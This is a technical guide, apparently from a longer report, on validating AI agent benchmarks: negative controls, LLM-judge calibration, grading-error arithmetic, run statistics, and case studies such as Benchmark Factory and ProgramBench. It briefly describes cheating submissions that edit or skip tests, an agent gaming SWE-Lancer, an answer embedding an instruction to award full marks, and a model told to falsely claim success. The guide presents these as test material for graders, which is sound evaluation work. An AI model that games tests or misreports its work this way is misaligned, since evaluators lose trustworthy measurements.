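| Lazy or plausible but wrong solutions | A repair to the ASCII validator only, or code that silently deletes the line break and accepts the username | Fail | Tests that are too weak |
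| A reader without the tests | Someone who sees only the bug report and the code lists what a solution must do | The list includes everything the tests check | An underspecified task |

### What each check can reveal

The reference solution should pass several times in a clean container, because an unstable test may pass once by luck. If it fails, the fault may be in the harness rather than the task. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes controls that failed on a set of bug-fixing tasks because the harness applied the reference and empty patches without first adding the official tests. The developers corrected the order and found no fault in the tasks.

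The second check uses negative controls, submissions that do no work and that a sound benchmark must reject. A submission that only adds a comment catches graders that just check whether a file changed. τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that gave credit for empty responses, would have failed this check on its impossible tasks. The right action on those tasks is to leave the airline's database alone, so a grader that checks only the database can't distinguish a correct refusal from an empty response. The builder also has to require something visible, such as a message telling the customer that the ticket can't be changed.

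The same idea works outside bug fixing. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must write an input that triggers a known security flaw. The grader runs the input on the program before and after the flaw was repaired. The input must crash the original version and run cleanly on the repaired one, since an input that crashes both has probably hit some other fault.

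A different correct solution is harder to obtain, because somebody has to write it, preferably after reading only the instructions. One may not be enough. If a grader rejects a fifth of the correct solutions that programmers would write, a single solution picked at random has only a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and five have a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The builder can improve these odds by choosing solutions that differ as much as possible from the reference, such as in function names, files or algorithm.

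Models' earlier attempts at a task are an easy source of varied solutions for checking its tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects 27,749 passing and 54,830 failing patches for 619 coding tasks, or about 45 and 89 per task. A builder can run new tests on patches like these and count how many correct ones the tests accept and how many incorrect ones they reject. But *SWEPatchTest* labels the patches using each benchmark's official tests, and 342 of the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks to be broken. A new test that corrected an official one would be counted as wrong, so a person needs to confirm at least some of the labels.

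For the fourth check, the builder writes wrong answers of the kind a hurried or dishonest programmer might submit. For example, an answer might do half the job, handle only the example in the instructions, switch off the feature under test, or edit the tests. A patch that marked the test for the bug as skipped would have exposed the defective check scripts in BenchMeUp.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in July 2025, covers many faults of this kind. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found grading flaws in seven. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random inputs missed too many cases. Zhu and colleagues give the example of relu, a function that replaces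 negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If every test input is negative, a program that always returns zero will pass.

Graders of written answers need to be tested on bad examples specific to that format. A grader that only searches for the right phrase may accept an answer that lists every possibility or puts "not" in front of the phrase. When Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, a benchmark on attacking vulnerable websites, they reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

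Software can also help the builder find wrong answers they didn't think of. PatchDiff, the test generator from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, generates tests that show where a passing patch behaves differently from the reference solution. If a person confirms that the difference is an error, the builder can add the test to the grader to catch similar patches. The builder should then repeat the earlier checks, because the new test may also reject correct answers.

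In the last check, someone compares the reader's list with the tests line by line. If a test checks something that isn't on the list, the builder can add the requirement to the instructions or drop the test. Adding it is easier, but after many additions the instructions may no longer resemble a real request. Snorkel AI shows a SWE-Bench Pro task whose instructions are 6,008 characters long and contain about 39 names from the code. A model that solves it has had far more guidance than most engineers get. Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish the hidden requirements that their tests assume, which would let outsiders do this comparison too.

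### When one agent writes everything

An agent that writes the instructions, the reference solution and the tests can repeat the same misunderstanding in all three. Suppose a coding agent writes a task to find a program's newest release in a list, but treats version numbers as decimals. It then ranks 1.9 as newer than 1.10, although 1.10 normally comes later. Its solution returns 1.9 and passes the test, because the test is based on the same mistake.

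This task passes the first two checks, because the reference solution agrees with the test and the untouched code returns nothing. If the same agent writes the alternative solution, the code will differ but will probably still compare version numbers as decimals. The reader check doesn't help much either, because "return the newest release" is a clear instruction. All the files in the task are consistent with each other, but the test fails a model that knows how version numbers work.

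The fault shows up when someone who hasn't seen the agent's solution or tests solves the task from the instructions. A different model can do this cheaply and will often catch a mistake like this one. It is less reliable where models share misconceptions, so a person should solve at least a sample of the tasks. Taking the reference solution from a real repair also reduces the risk, but the agent can still misread the repair when it writes the instructions.

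### ExpertCrowd-SWE's automatic controls

In November, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presented a coding benchmark with the first two checks built into every task. Engineers from Toptal, a network of freelance specialists, wrote the 100 tasks for codebases they knew. They could use AI to set up the environments, but not to invent a task or write its reference solution.

The software builds a task's container only if the reference solution scores exactly 1 and both the untouched code and a comment-only change score 0. Each grader has several weighted criteria, typically ten, and every criterion must pass on the reference solution and fail on the other two submissions.

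This prevents a common mistake in which unchanged code earns points. A test that an existing feature still works will pass on the unchanged code, so it can't be a criterion that earns points. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* can instead use such a test as a gate, which earns no points if passed but reduces the whole score to zero if failed. The graders also have blockers, which are essential criteria that cap the score, for example at 0.6, if the solution fails them. Across 3,495 runs of seven models, blockers lowered the score in 7.8% of runs and gates reduced it to zero in 2.3%.

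Nearly half of the tasks also have control patches, extra solutions that the grader must classify correctly. There are valid alternatives for 35 tasks, cheating patches for 30, and lazy or empty patches for 42. The other 65 tasks have no valid alternative, so the automatic controls can't show whether their graders reject other valid approaches. A senior engineer did review every task, including its grader and some trial runs.

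A task on Asynq, a library for scheduling background jobs, shows why alternative solutions matter. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%, although its score on the whole benchmark is less than half that of Opus 5.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues call this the clearest case of gates catching bad changes that ordinary tests would reward. They may be right, but a gate that wrongly rejected one valid approach could produce the same pattern. Someone would have to read the rejected patches to find out.

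*ExpertCrowd-SWE* is good evidence that a builder can automate these controls for a large benchmark, but it doesn't yet show how many grading errors remain. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge audit the graders and to publish how often the judge disagrees with them.

### ProgramBench's agent-written tests

ProgramBench, in which models rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code, relies much more on AI. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each original program, including its source code, and recorded how the program responded to different inputs. This produced almost 249,000 tests for 200 programs. About a fifth came from the projects' own tests, and the agent wrote the rest.

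*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) describes three filters for tests. A program first flags weak tests for the agent to rewrite, such as tests that accept either of two outputs or only check that the software exits without an error. The pipeline then discards tests that the original program doesn't pass consistently and tests that a dummy program passes.

The first filter reduced the average share of a task's tests that the dummy passed from 18.5% to 3.7%. The stricter tests also lowered the pass rates of four frontier models by 20 to 30 percentage points, though the models' ranking stayed the same. An agent that gets no feedback on the quality of its tests will therefore probably write many that are too easy.

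Running the tests on the original program is a weaker check here than it would be for a bug fix, because the agent recorded the expected outputs from that same program. It catches coding mistakes and random behaviour, but it can't show whether the tests are fair to a model that hasn't seen the source code. Yang and colleagues argue that the tests are fair, because the model can run the original and see any behaviour they check. They also report that an audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation.

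*Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an independent check, contradicts this. In the task based on seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences, the tests cover two subcommands, `hrum` and `kfreq`, that don't appear in the documentation the model receives. A model could run them only if it guessed that they exist. The agent that wrote the tests had the source code, so it didn't have to guess. A reader with only the model's materials would probably have left both subcommands off the list.

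A single example doesn't show how common unfair tests are, but even rare ones matter because a model must pass every test to solve a ProgramBench task. The median task has 770 tests. If one test in a thousand were unfair, and these were spread at random, the chance that a task of this size had none would be 0.999⁷⁷⁰, or about 46%. More than half of such tasks would be practically impossible to solve completely. None of the nine models in the original paper fully solved a task, and the best passed at least 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. Some of those failures may be due to unfair tests, although rebuilding a program like FFmpeg, which processes video and audio, would be very hard even with fair tests.

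A reader who commented on the seqtk finding was also concerned that, in one task, the benchmark ignored 79 tests, about a tenth of the total, because the original program failed them. This is mostly a sign that the filter worked, since ignored tests don't affect the score, but it also suggests that about one in ten of the tests for that program were wrong or unstable when the agent wrote them.

### What ProgramBench Vetted changed

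After auditing the released benchmark, Vetto built ProgramBench Vetted, which has 50 tasks and extra controls in four areas.

| Area | Original ProgramBench | ProgramBench Vetted |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate tests | Filters judge each test separately | Up to 15 independent attempts by five models, after which Vetto removes tests that repeat each other |
| Environment | A new container with only the program, its documentation and some test files | Agents look for faults and leaked information, and other agents repair them |
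| Cheating | No internet access, and the model can run the program but not read it | Agents also try to exploit the task and its grader |
| Fairness | An audit of tests against documentation | Agents review the tests, and people handle unclear cases and make the final decision |

Duplicates matter because ProgramBench also reports the share of tests a model passes. If 40 tests check one feature and two check another, the first feature counts 20 times as much towards that share. Duplicates don't affect whether a model passes every test.

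The seqtk example gives some independent support to Vetto's criticism of fairness. Its criticism of the environments is harder to assess. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that early versions left revealing build files behind, and they moved each program to a separate container to prevent this. Vetto's audit suggests that some environment faults remained, but Vetto benefits commercially if buyers think so. Vetto's pipeline keeps the original benchmark's checks against the real program and a dummy.

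Vetto's published model results for its 50 tasks don't show how much the repairs changed the scores. The tasks are a new set built on the same idea as the originals, so a higher score could come from fairer tests or easier programs. A better comparison would be to grade models' existing solutions to the original tasks with both the old tests and repaired ones.

### Working code that maintainers would reject

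A grader can pass all of these checks and still accept work that its intended users would reject. In August 2025, METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. One of the four lacked part of the core functionality, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing solution ready, compared with 1.3 hours for the original developers to do a whole task. These figures are rough, the sample is tiny, and the reviewers didn't maintain either project.

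METR (2026) repeated the comparison with better controls in its March review of SWE-bench Verified solutions. Four maintainers judged 296 patches by five models, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The models' merge rate was 35 percentage points below their test score, and still about 24 points below after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness.

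If a grader passes a solution that a reviewer rejects for style, that is a false pass if the builder claims the benchmark shows that a model can replace a developer's contribution, but not if the builder only claims to measure bug fixing. The builder therefore has to decide what a right answer is before counting the grader's errors.

The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. Snorkel AI reports that Claude Opus 5.5 solves 61.8% of the tasks in Senior SWE-Bench by the basic standard and 39.3% when the code must also meet the benchmark's standards of taste. So a gap of this kind still exists, but its size is uncertain because Luu found that the length limit rejected a good solution and that the judge's verdicts were unstable.

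### When to use an LLM judge

A builder needs an LLM judge when ordinary code can't check what matters, for instance whether an explanation is clear or a progress report is honest. A mechanical rule is usually safer when it can replace the judgement. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, LLM judges grade parts of ten tasks, and their grades account for only 0.85% of the total weight.

In ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues replaced LLM judges with a block on internet access. They had first given models internet access and had nine LLM judges, three from each of three model families, look for cheating. The judges' agreement was only moderate (0.57, where 1 is perfect). In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had read the source code of libraries that the original program used, but not of the program itself. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. Adding judges wouldn't have settled the question, because the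 rule was unclear.

When a judge is unavoidable, the builder can calibrate it on human labels:

1. Collect real answers from several models, and add some known bad ones, such as an empty answer, a polished but wrong one, and one that contains an instruction to give full marks.
2. Have two people label each answer without seeing the judge's verdict. If they often disagree, rewrite the grading rules before testing the judge.
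3. Use some of the labelled answers to improve the judge's prompt, and set the rest aside to measure its accuracy.
4. Count the right answers it accepts and the wrong answers it accepts separately.
5. Have it grade the same answers several times, and repeat the whole test whenever the judge model changes.

Judges' verdicts need to be checked against known answers even when two judges agree. Yan describes ExploitGym, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether agents had exploited the intended security flaw, and reports 94% agreement on 313 tasks. That shows the verdicts were consistent, but both models could make the same mistake. For example, two judges that approved every exploit would always agree, whether or not the exploits used the intended flaw.

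A judge can also agree with people on most answers and still accept many of the wrong ones. Suppose people label 200 answers that the builder has set aside, and find 120 right and 80 wrong. If the judge accepts 108 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones, it agrees with people on 172 of the 200, or 86%, but accepts 20% of the wrong answers.

### How grading errors change a score

The effect of these errors on a score depends on three quantities. Let p be the model's true success rate, a the share of its right answers that the grader accepts, and b the share of its wrong answers that the grader accepts. A model can pass a task in two ways. It can give a right answer that the grader accepts, which happens with probability p·a, or a wrong answer that the grader accepts, which happens with probability (1−p)·b. The observed pass rate q is the sum:

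q = p·a + (1−p)·b

Suppose a grader passes correct solutions with probability a = 0.8 and incorrect ones with probability b = 0.1. A model with a true success rate of 60% then scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%, and one with a true rate of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 59%. Both scores are too low, and the true difference of 10 points appears as 7. In general, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by a − b. With these values, a perfect model would score 80%, and a model that always failed would score 10%.

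More runs don't remove this distortion, but if the builder knows a and b, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

p = (q − b) / (a − b)

For the judge above, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, so an observed score of 55% implies a true rate of 0.35 / 0.7, or 50%. But the estimate of b comes from only 80 wrong answers, so its real value could plausibly be from about 11% to 29%. Even if a is exactly right, the true success rate could then be from 43% to 56%. The correction helps show how serious the errors are, but it is too imprecise to rank models with similar scores.

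Grading errors don't change the expected order of the models as long as a and b are the same for every model and a is larger than b. The order can reverse when a or b differs between models, as in this example.

| Model | True success rate (p) | Right answers accepted (a) | Wrong answers accepted (b) | Observed score (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 75% | 5% | 54% |
| Second | 60% | 90% | 15% | 60% |

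The first model is better by 10 points but scores 6 points lower. This could happen if it writes valid solutions in its own way and strict tests reject many of them. The second model might have memorized the original project's code in training and use the names the tests expect. It might also write more quick fixes that work only on the tested inputs.

A smaller difference can be enough. If b is 10% for both models and the grader accepts 80% of the first model's right answers, the second model overtakes the first once the grader accepts about 92% of its right answers. Tests that favour one company's coding habits could therefore produce a false ranking without rejecting an unusual number of right answers overall.

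The known answers can show that a grader makes such errors, but they don't give the values of a and b, because the builder chose answers that were likely to cause trouble rather than a random sample of what models submit. To estimate a and b, someone has to review a random sample of a model's real passes and failures.

In METR's repeat, maintainers also looked at patches that had failed the tests, and found valid ones for only one of 27 bugs. That result describes how often a failure was wrong, which is different from a, the share of right answers that the grader accepts. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that 54 of the passes and 4 of the 40 failures are right. The model then gave 58 right answers, of which the grader accepted 54, so a is about 93%. It gave 42 wrong answers, of which the grader accepted 6, so b, the share of wrong answers accepted, is about 14%.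 The builder has to repeat this review for each model, because a and b may differ between models.

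## Using trial runs to find out whether the scores mean anything

Known-answer checks test one task and its grader at a time. In a trial run, the builder tests the whole draft benchmark by running several models on it and looking at the pattern of scores. This works best with models whose relative strength the builder already knows, because suspicious patterns are then easier to spot.

| What the builder sees | Possible causes | What to check next |
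|---|---|---|
| Every model passes nearly every task | Easy tasks or a lenient grader | Known wrong answers |
| Every model fails the same task | A hard task, a broken environment or an unstated requirement | The reference solution and the models' logs |
| One model scores close to zero | Low ability, a wrong model name or a missing tool | Whether the model did any work |
| A weaker model beats a stronger one | Chance, a grading error or a real difference in ability | The tasks on which the two models differ |
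| One model gets different scores in two runs | Normal variation, an unstable test or leftovers in the container | More runs in clean containers |

Even a perfect pattern may reflect the models' general capability rather than the ability in the benchmark's title.

### How Benchmark Factory works

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that automates trial runs and the repairs that follow. An agent builds a benchmark, runs models on it, and changes it until the stronger models score higher. Meta wanted to compare coding agents on its own code, which public benchmarks don't cover.

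Each task comes from a change that Meta's engineers had already merged. The tested model receives the change's title and summary and the code as it was before the change. The code is private, so models are unlikely to have seen the answer in training. The five benchmarks in the study had no suitable tests, so GPT-5.5 compared each submission with the engineers' version and scored it from 0 to 100. A submission passed if its score reached a threshold, such as 75.

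The agent works in a loop:

1. It explores Meta's records and writes a query that selects past changes, for example by size or date. It also writes the instructions and the settings for the run.
2. It runs four models on the tasks. For most of the benchmarks, these were Claude Opus 4.7 in the top group, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the middle, and Opus 4.5 at the bottom.
3. It separates infrastructure failures from real ones and checks two conditions. Each model must beat every model in a lower group by at least 5 percentage points, and every pass rate must be between 10% and 85%.
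4. If the draft fails, the agent works out why, makes a repair and runs the models again. After five failed rounds, a person decides whether the tasks can't separate the models, the software is faulty or the expected order is wrong.

Shahidi and colleagues call the two conditions quality anchors. Nobody has to label individual tasks to apply them. People do choose the groups and the margin, and a person reviewed every acceptance. One round takes about 480 runs and can finish within a few hours. The agent needed two rounds for one benchmark and five for another.

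### Why repairs come in a fixed order

An agent that may change anything can always produce the expected ranking. If the top model wrote the longest answers, for instance, the agent could make the grader reward length. Benchmark Factory therefore starts with the repairs that leave the least room to tailor the benchmark to the models in the trial. The agent first rewrites the query, then changes how it presents the tasks, then fixes the software that runs them. Next it inspects tasks that all the models pass or all the models fail, and may drop one only if the task itself is defective. It changes the pass threshold last.

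In one case, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, a gap smaller than the 5-point margin. The agent rewrote the query to select larger changes, with three to six files and at least 50 lines. This replaced 81 of the 96 tasks, and the scores became 67% and 59%. A person can inspect a rule like this, and it doesn't select tasks by which model passed them. But it also narrows the benchmark's coverage to larger changes, and small changes may be a large part of the developers' work.

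The agent can't change the grader or the expected order of the models. Both stay fixed unless evidence from outside the draft, such as the result of running the code, shows that they are wrong. When Sonnet 4.6 at least matched Opus 4.6 under three graders and a check that ran the code, the researchers put the two models in the same group instead of looking for tasks that would separate them. Keeping the same grader also keeps scores comparable. On two related benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ranked the agents in the same order when used as graders, but Opus gave scores about 11.5 points higher.

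An early mistake shows why the threshold comes last. Opus 4.5 scored 0% because the agent had used an invalid model name. The agent mistook the score for a sign of low ability and lowered the threshold from 80 to 60, which left three of the models within 1.2 points of each other. The system accepted the benchmark, and the researchers later retracted it. The agent now has to check that a model used a normal number of turns, tool calls and tokens before interpreting its score.

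The agent also sets aside a fifth of the tasks as a holdout. The models attempt these in every round, but the agent may not use the results to choose a repair or accept the benchmark. If the repairs suited only the tasks the agent was working on, the models' scores should follow the expected order less closely on the holdout.

Holdouts are a fairly weak safeguard in practice. The agent can see the holdout results, and a new query may lead to a new holdout, which happened three times for one benchmark. Most holdouts had fewer than 25 graded tasks, and one benchmark had none. The top model beat the bottom one on every holdout with recorded results, but in one case Sonnet 4.6 tied with the top model.

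### How far chance can move a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. The standard error measures how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a pass rate p on n independent tasks, it is

standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

A score of 60% on 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 50% to 70%.

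That interval is slightly too narrow for small benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulations with 100 tasks, such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The choice of interval makes little difference for a score of 60 out of 100, but it matters for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model passes all of 20 tasks, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail. The Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

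TASTE, a benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. It has 92 pairs, and frontier models scored from about 41% to 60%. Guessing would give 50% on average, with a standard error of 5.2 points, so even the best score is less than two standard errors above chance.

Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than comparing two separate scores. Suppose the first model passes 60 of 100 tasks and the second passes 66:

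| | Second model passes | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First model passes** | 57 | 3 |
| **First model fails** | 9 | 31 |

If the builder treats the two models' scores as unrelated, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 6.8 points. A paired comparison, which uses the difference on each task, reduces the standard error to 3.4 points because many of the same tasks are easy or hard for both models.

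The exact version of this comparison, McNemar's test, uses only the 12 tasks on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these tasks, and the chance that the second model would win at least nine would be 299/4,096, or about 7%. This one-sided p-value is too high to rule out luck by the usual 5% standard.

With only three such tasks, even three wins give a p-value of 0.5³, or 0.125. Five wins out of five would give 0.031. These one-sided values are valid only if the builder predicted the winner before the run. Otherwise, the builder should double them.

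A builder can also estimate how many tasks a comparison needs. Let d be the share of tasks on which the models differ, and δ the difference in scores that the builder wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, Miller's formula for pass-or-fail tasks becomes roughly

n = 7.85 × d / δ²

If the models get different results on 12% of the tasks, detecting a 6-point difference in their scores takes about 260 tasks, and a 3-point difference takes about 1,050. Miller likewise suggests at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark. Few builders of agent benchmarks can produce that many, so most can detect only larger differences.

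These formulas assume that tasks are independent. DROP, a reading benchmark, asks many questions about each passage, and Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised one standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does both paired comparisons and the adjustment for related tasks, so builders don't have to write that code themselves.

### Repeated runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran 12 configurations ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

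Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero did not stop runs from differing. On one Django task, two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The other searched the whole folder and fixed the problem.

The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Scores on a draft with 100 similar tasks would vary more, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points.

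A benchmark's total score can stay nearly the same across runs even when the results of individual tests change. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one configuration five times, and the overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. A builder who sees this should check whether the model's work changed or the test produced different results for the same work.

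Another reason to look beyond the total is that a single task can have a large effect on it. In a run described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. Without repeated runs, nobody could tell whether the overall lead would last.

More runs can't replace more tasks, because ten runs on 100 tasks give a good estimate of how a model does on those 100, but not on other tasks of the same kind. In an example where the model's chance of solving each task is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, Miller calculates that running each task twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and four times by half. No number of runs could reduce it by more than two thirds.

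*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) uses a small pilot to choose the number of repeats. The pilot runs 100 tasks ten times and compares the variation between runs with the variation between tasks. Once there are enough repeats to make the variation between runs much smaller than the variation between tasks, more runs are a poor use of money.

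Repeated runs also allow a null test, in which the builder enters the same model twice under different names. If the analysis regularly shows a significant difference between the two entries, something is wrong with the harness or the statistics. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar test.

### Benchmark Factory on unseen configurations

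The agent kept repairing each draft until the models used for construction ranked in the expected order, so their ranking proves little. Shahidi and colleagues therefore froze the five accepted benchmarks, drew new tasks with the same queries, and made two comparisons that the agent had never used.

| Comparison | Pass rates | Difference and 95% interval | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 against GPT-5.4 | 65.8% and 60.5% | 5.3 points (1.6 to 8.9) | 0.004 |
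| Claude Opus 4.7 at high against low reasoning effort | 60.6% and 54.4% | 6.2 points (2.2 to 10.2) | 0.002 |

The expected winner was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons on individual benchmarks. In the tenth, the GPT models differed on only four of 42 tasks and GPT-5.4 won three of them, which is no evidence either way. The p-values in the table come from about 550 tasks pooled across the five benchmarks, so they support the method as a whole much better than they support any one benchmark.

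Some of the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also comes from runs that produced no output, which counted as failures. These made up 10% of GPT-5.4's runs and 7% of GPT-5.5's. On tasks where both models submitted something, the difference was 3.9 points. GPT-5.5 was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own work. That concern doesn't apply to the reasoning-effort comparison, where the same Claude model did all the tasks.

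### Benchmarks broken on purpose

A negative control for a whole benchmark is a version the builder knows is bad. Shahidi and colleagues made six, one from trivial code changes and five with broken graders, and the anchors rejected all of them.

| What was wrong | Pass rates | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks needed changes of only one to five lines | 91–95% | Too easy, and the models scored too close together |
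| The grader had the reference solutions of other tasks | 0% | Every model failed everything |
| The grader read the model's account of its work, not the code | 90–96% | Scores too high |
| The grader had no reference solution | 90–100% | Scores too high |
| The grader looked only at length | 54–65% | Poor ranking |
| The pass threshold was 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | Scores too high |

The tests of the graders are less decisive than they look. On the 52 tasks used in these tests, the real grader would also have failed the anchors, because one pair of models differed on only three tasks and another on only seven. The researchers had written a looser rule before rescoring the answers. The real grader passed under that rule, and the five broken ones still failed.

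More worryingly, three of the broken graders ranked every pair of models correctly by average score. One of them did not check the code at all. It failed only the upper limit on pass rates, and with a threshold of 94 it would have met both conditions. The accepted benchmarks used thresholds between 60 and 80, but the example shows that a correct ranking is weak evidence of a good grader.

A known-answer check is better at catching a grader that accepts the model's claims without checking them. On a separate 40-task benchmark, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.8 to make no edits and claim success. Its pass rate fell from 76% to 0%, so that benchmark's grader did not give credit for the false claims.

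They also tested whether luck alone could produce the expected ranking. They shuffled the results within each task so that no model was really better, then simulated 20,000 drafts. At most 0.22% passed on the first attempt, and at most 1.4% passed within five attempts. But the simulation redrew results at random, and an agent that studies each failure before choosing a repair is more likely to fit the benchmark to the models.

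### Is the method circular?

Requiring a benchmark to rank certain models in a certain order is partly circular, because the benchmark can't then serve as evidence for that order. The problem is worse when a builder selects individual tasks by whether they produce the expected order. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, treat it as a flaw when a larger model fails a question that a smaller model from the same family passes. They kept about 35% of the questions from existing benchmarks, favouring those with few such reversals and large differences between models.

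In mathematics, the gap between the largest and smallest Qwen2.5-Instruct models grew from 35.7 to 73.1 points after this selection. Qian and colleagues had used those models to choose the questions. For the Qwen2.5-Base models, which they had not used, the gap grew only from 33.0 to 43.9 points. The two families aren't identical, but the smaller increase suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from fitting the questions to the models used to choose them.

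Requiring models to rank in the expected order can also hide a surprising but true result. GPT-5.5 is eighth of 11 models on SWE-bench Verified but second on the benchmark in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests judgement in long tasks. A builder who insisted on the SWE-bench order would have treated that difference as an error and removed it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 models as LLM judges on three benchmarks, and ten of them moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Some of these shifts reflect different abilities, and others come from scores that were very close together.

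Other surprises do come from errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* reports that DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before researchers corrected the benchmark and the second-highest afterward. An unexpected ranking is therefore a good reason to investigate, but not enough reason to change the tasks.

Shahidi and colleagues address the objection partly by applying their conditions only to total scores, so a task that a weaker model solves and a stronger one fails can stay. They also allow the agent to remove tasks only for defects, and they put models of similar strength in the same group. Finally, they use comparisons on unseen configurations to check whether the ranking carries over.

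This answer works well for individual tasks, but less well for a whole benchmark that gives a surprising result. One draft kept ranking a bottom-group model above a middle-group one, including on the holdout. The researchers rejected it, then built a replacement from a wider set of projects and tested different models. They never found out whether the surprising order was real. Both comparisons on unseen configurations also had an expected winner, so they don't show that the method would preserve a true but unexpected result.

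### Faults that lower every score

The anchors also don't reveal faults that affect all models equally. Suppose two models would pass 70% and 60% of the tasks if every task were sound, but a fifth of them are impossible. Their scores fall to 56% and 48%, which are still in the expected order, more than 5 points apart and within the allowed range.

Shahidi and colleagues found faults of this kind when three engineers reviewed 30 tasks from the five benchmarks. The engineers rated 15 tasks good, nine acceptable and six poor. Four of the poor tasks were unclear or underspecified, and the other two specified too much. If the sample is representative, the share of poor tasks could plausibly be between 10% and 37%.

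The engineers also checked 58 of the grader's verdicts and judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed work that should have passed, because the task description had left out details such as specific values. Only one engineer reviewed each task, and the engineers could see the grader's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Shahidi and colleagues accept that the anchors are necessary but not sufficient, and plan to add a filter for underspecified tasks.

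With enough models, statistics can point to some faulty tasks. Models that do well on the rest of a benchmark should usually do better on a sound question than models that do poorly. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* flags questions that break this pattern. Experts reviewed 50 flagged questions from each of nine benchmarks, and on the benchmark where the method did best, 84% were faulty. The method works best with 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, far more than the four in a Benchmark Factory round. It also doesn't work on questions that every model fails.

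### Reading the logs

When every model fails a task, the builder has to look at what the models did. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 13 models on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They began with tasks that agents almost never passed and tasks on which more capable agents did worse. Two LLM judges, who weren't shown the grade, then read the instructions, the log, the submission and the reference answer and decided whether the submission should have passed. The researchers checked each task by hand.

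Twenty-five of the 50 tasks turned out to be faulty. In nine, the reference answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Another eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. These faults made the models look much less reliable than they were. Removing the faulty tasks raised the models' average chance of passing a task five times in a row from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

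Logs also help separate a model's failures from the harness's. If a model read the relevant code and then chose the wrong repair, the failure is the model's. If its tools returned errors, its container lacked a program or the run hit a time limit before the model could submit, the builder should fix the setup and run the task again. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) removed a τ-bench scaffold from its analysis after logs revealed a major bug in it.

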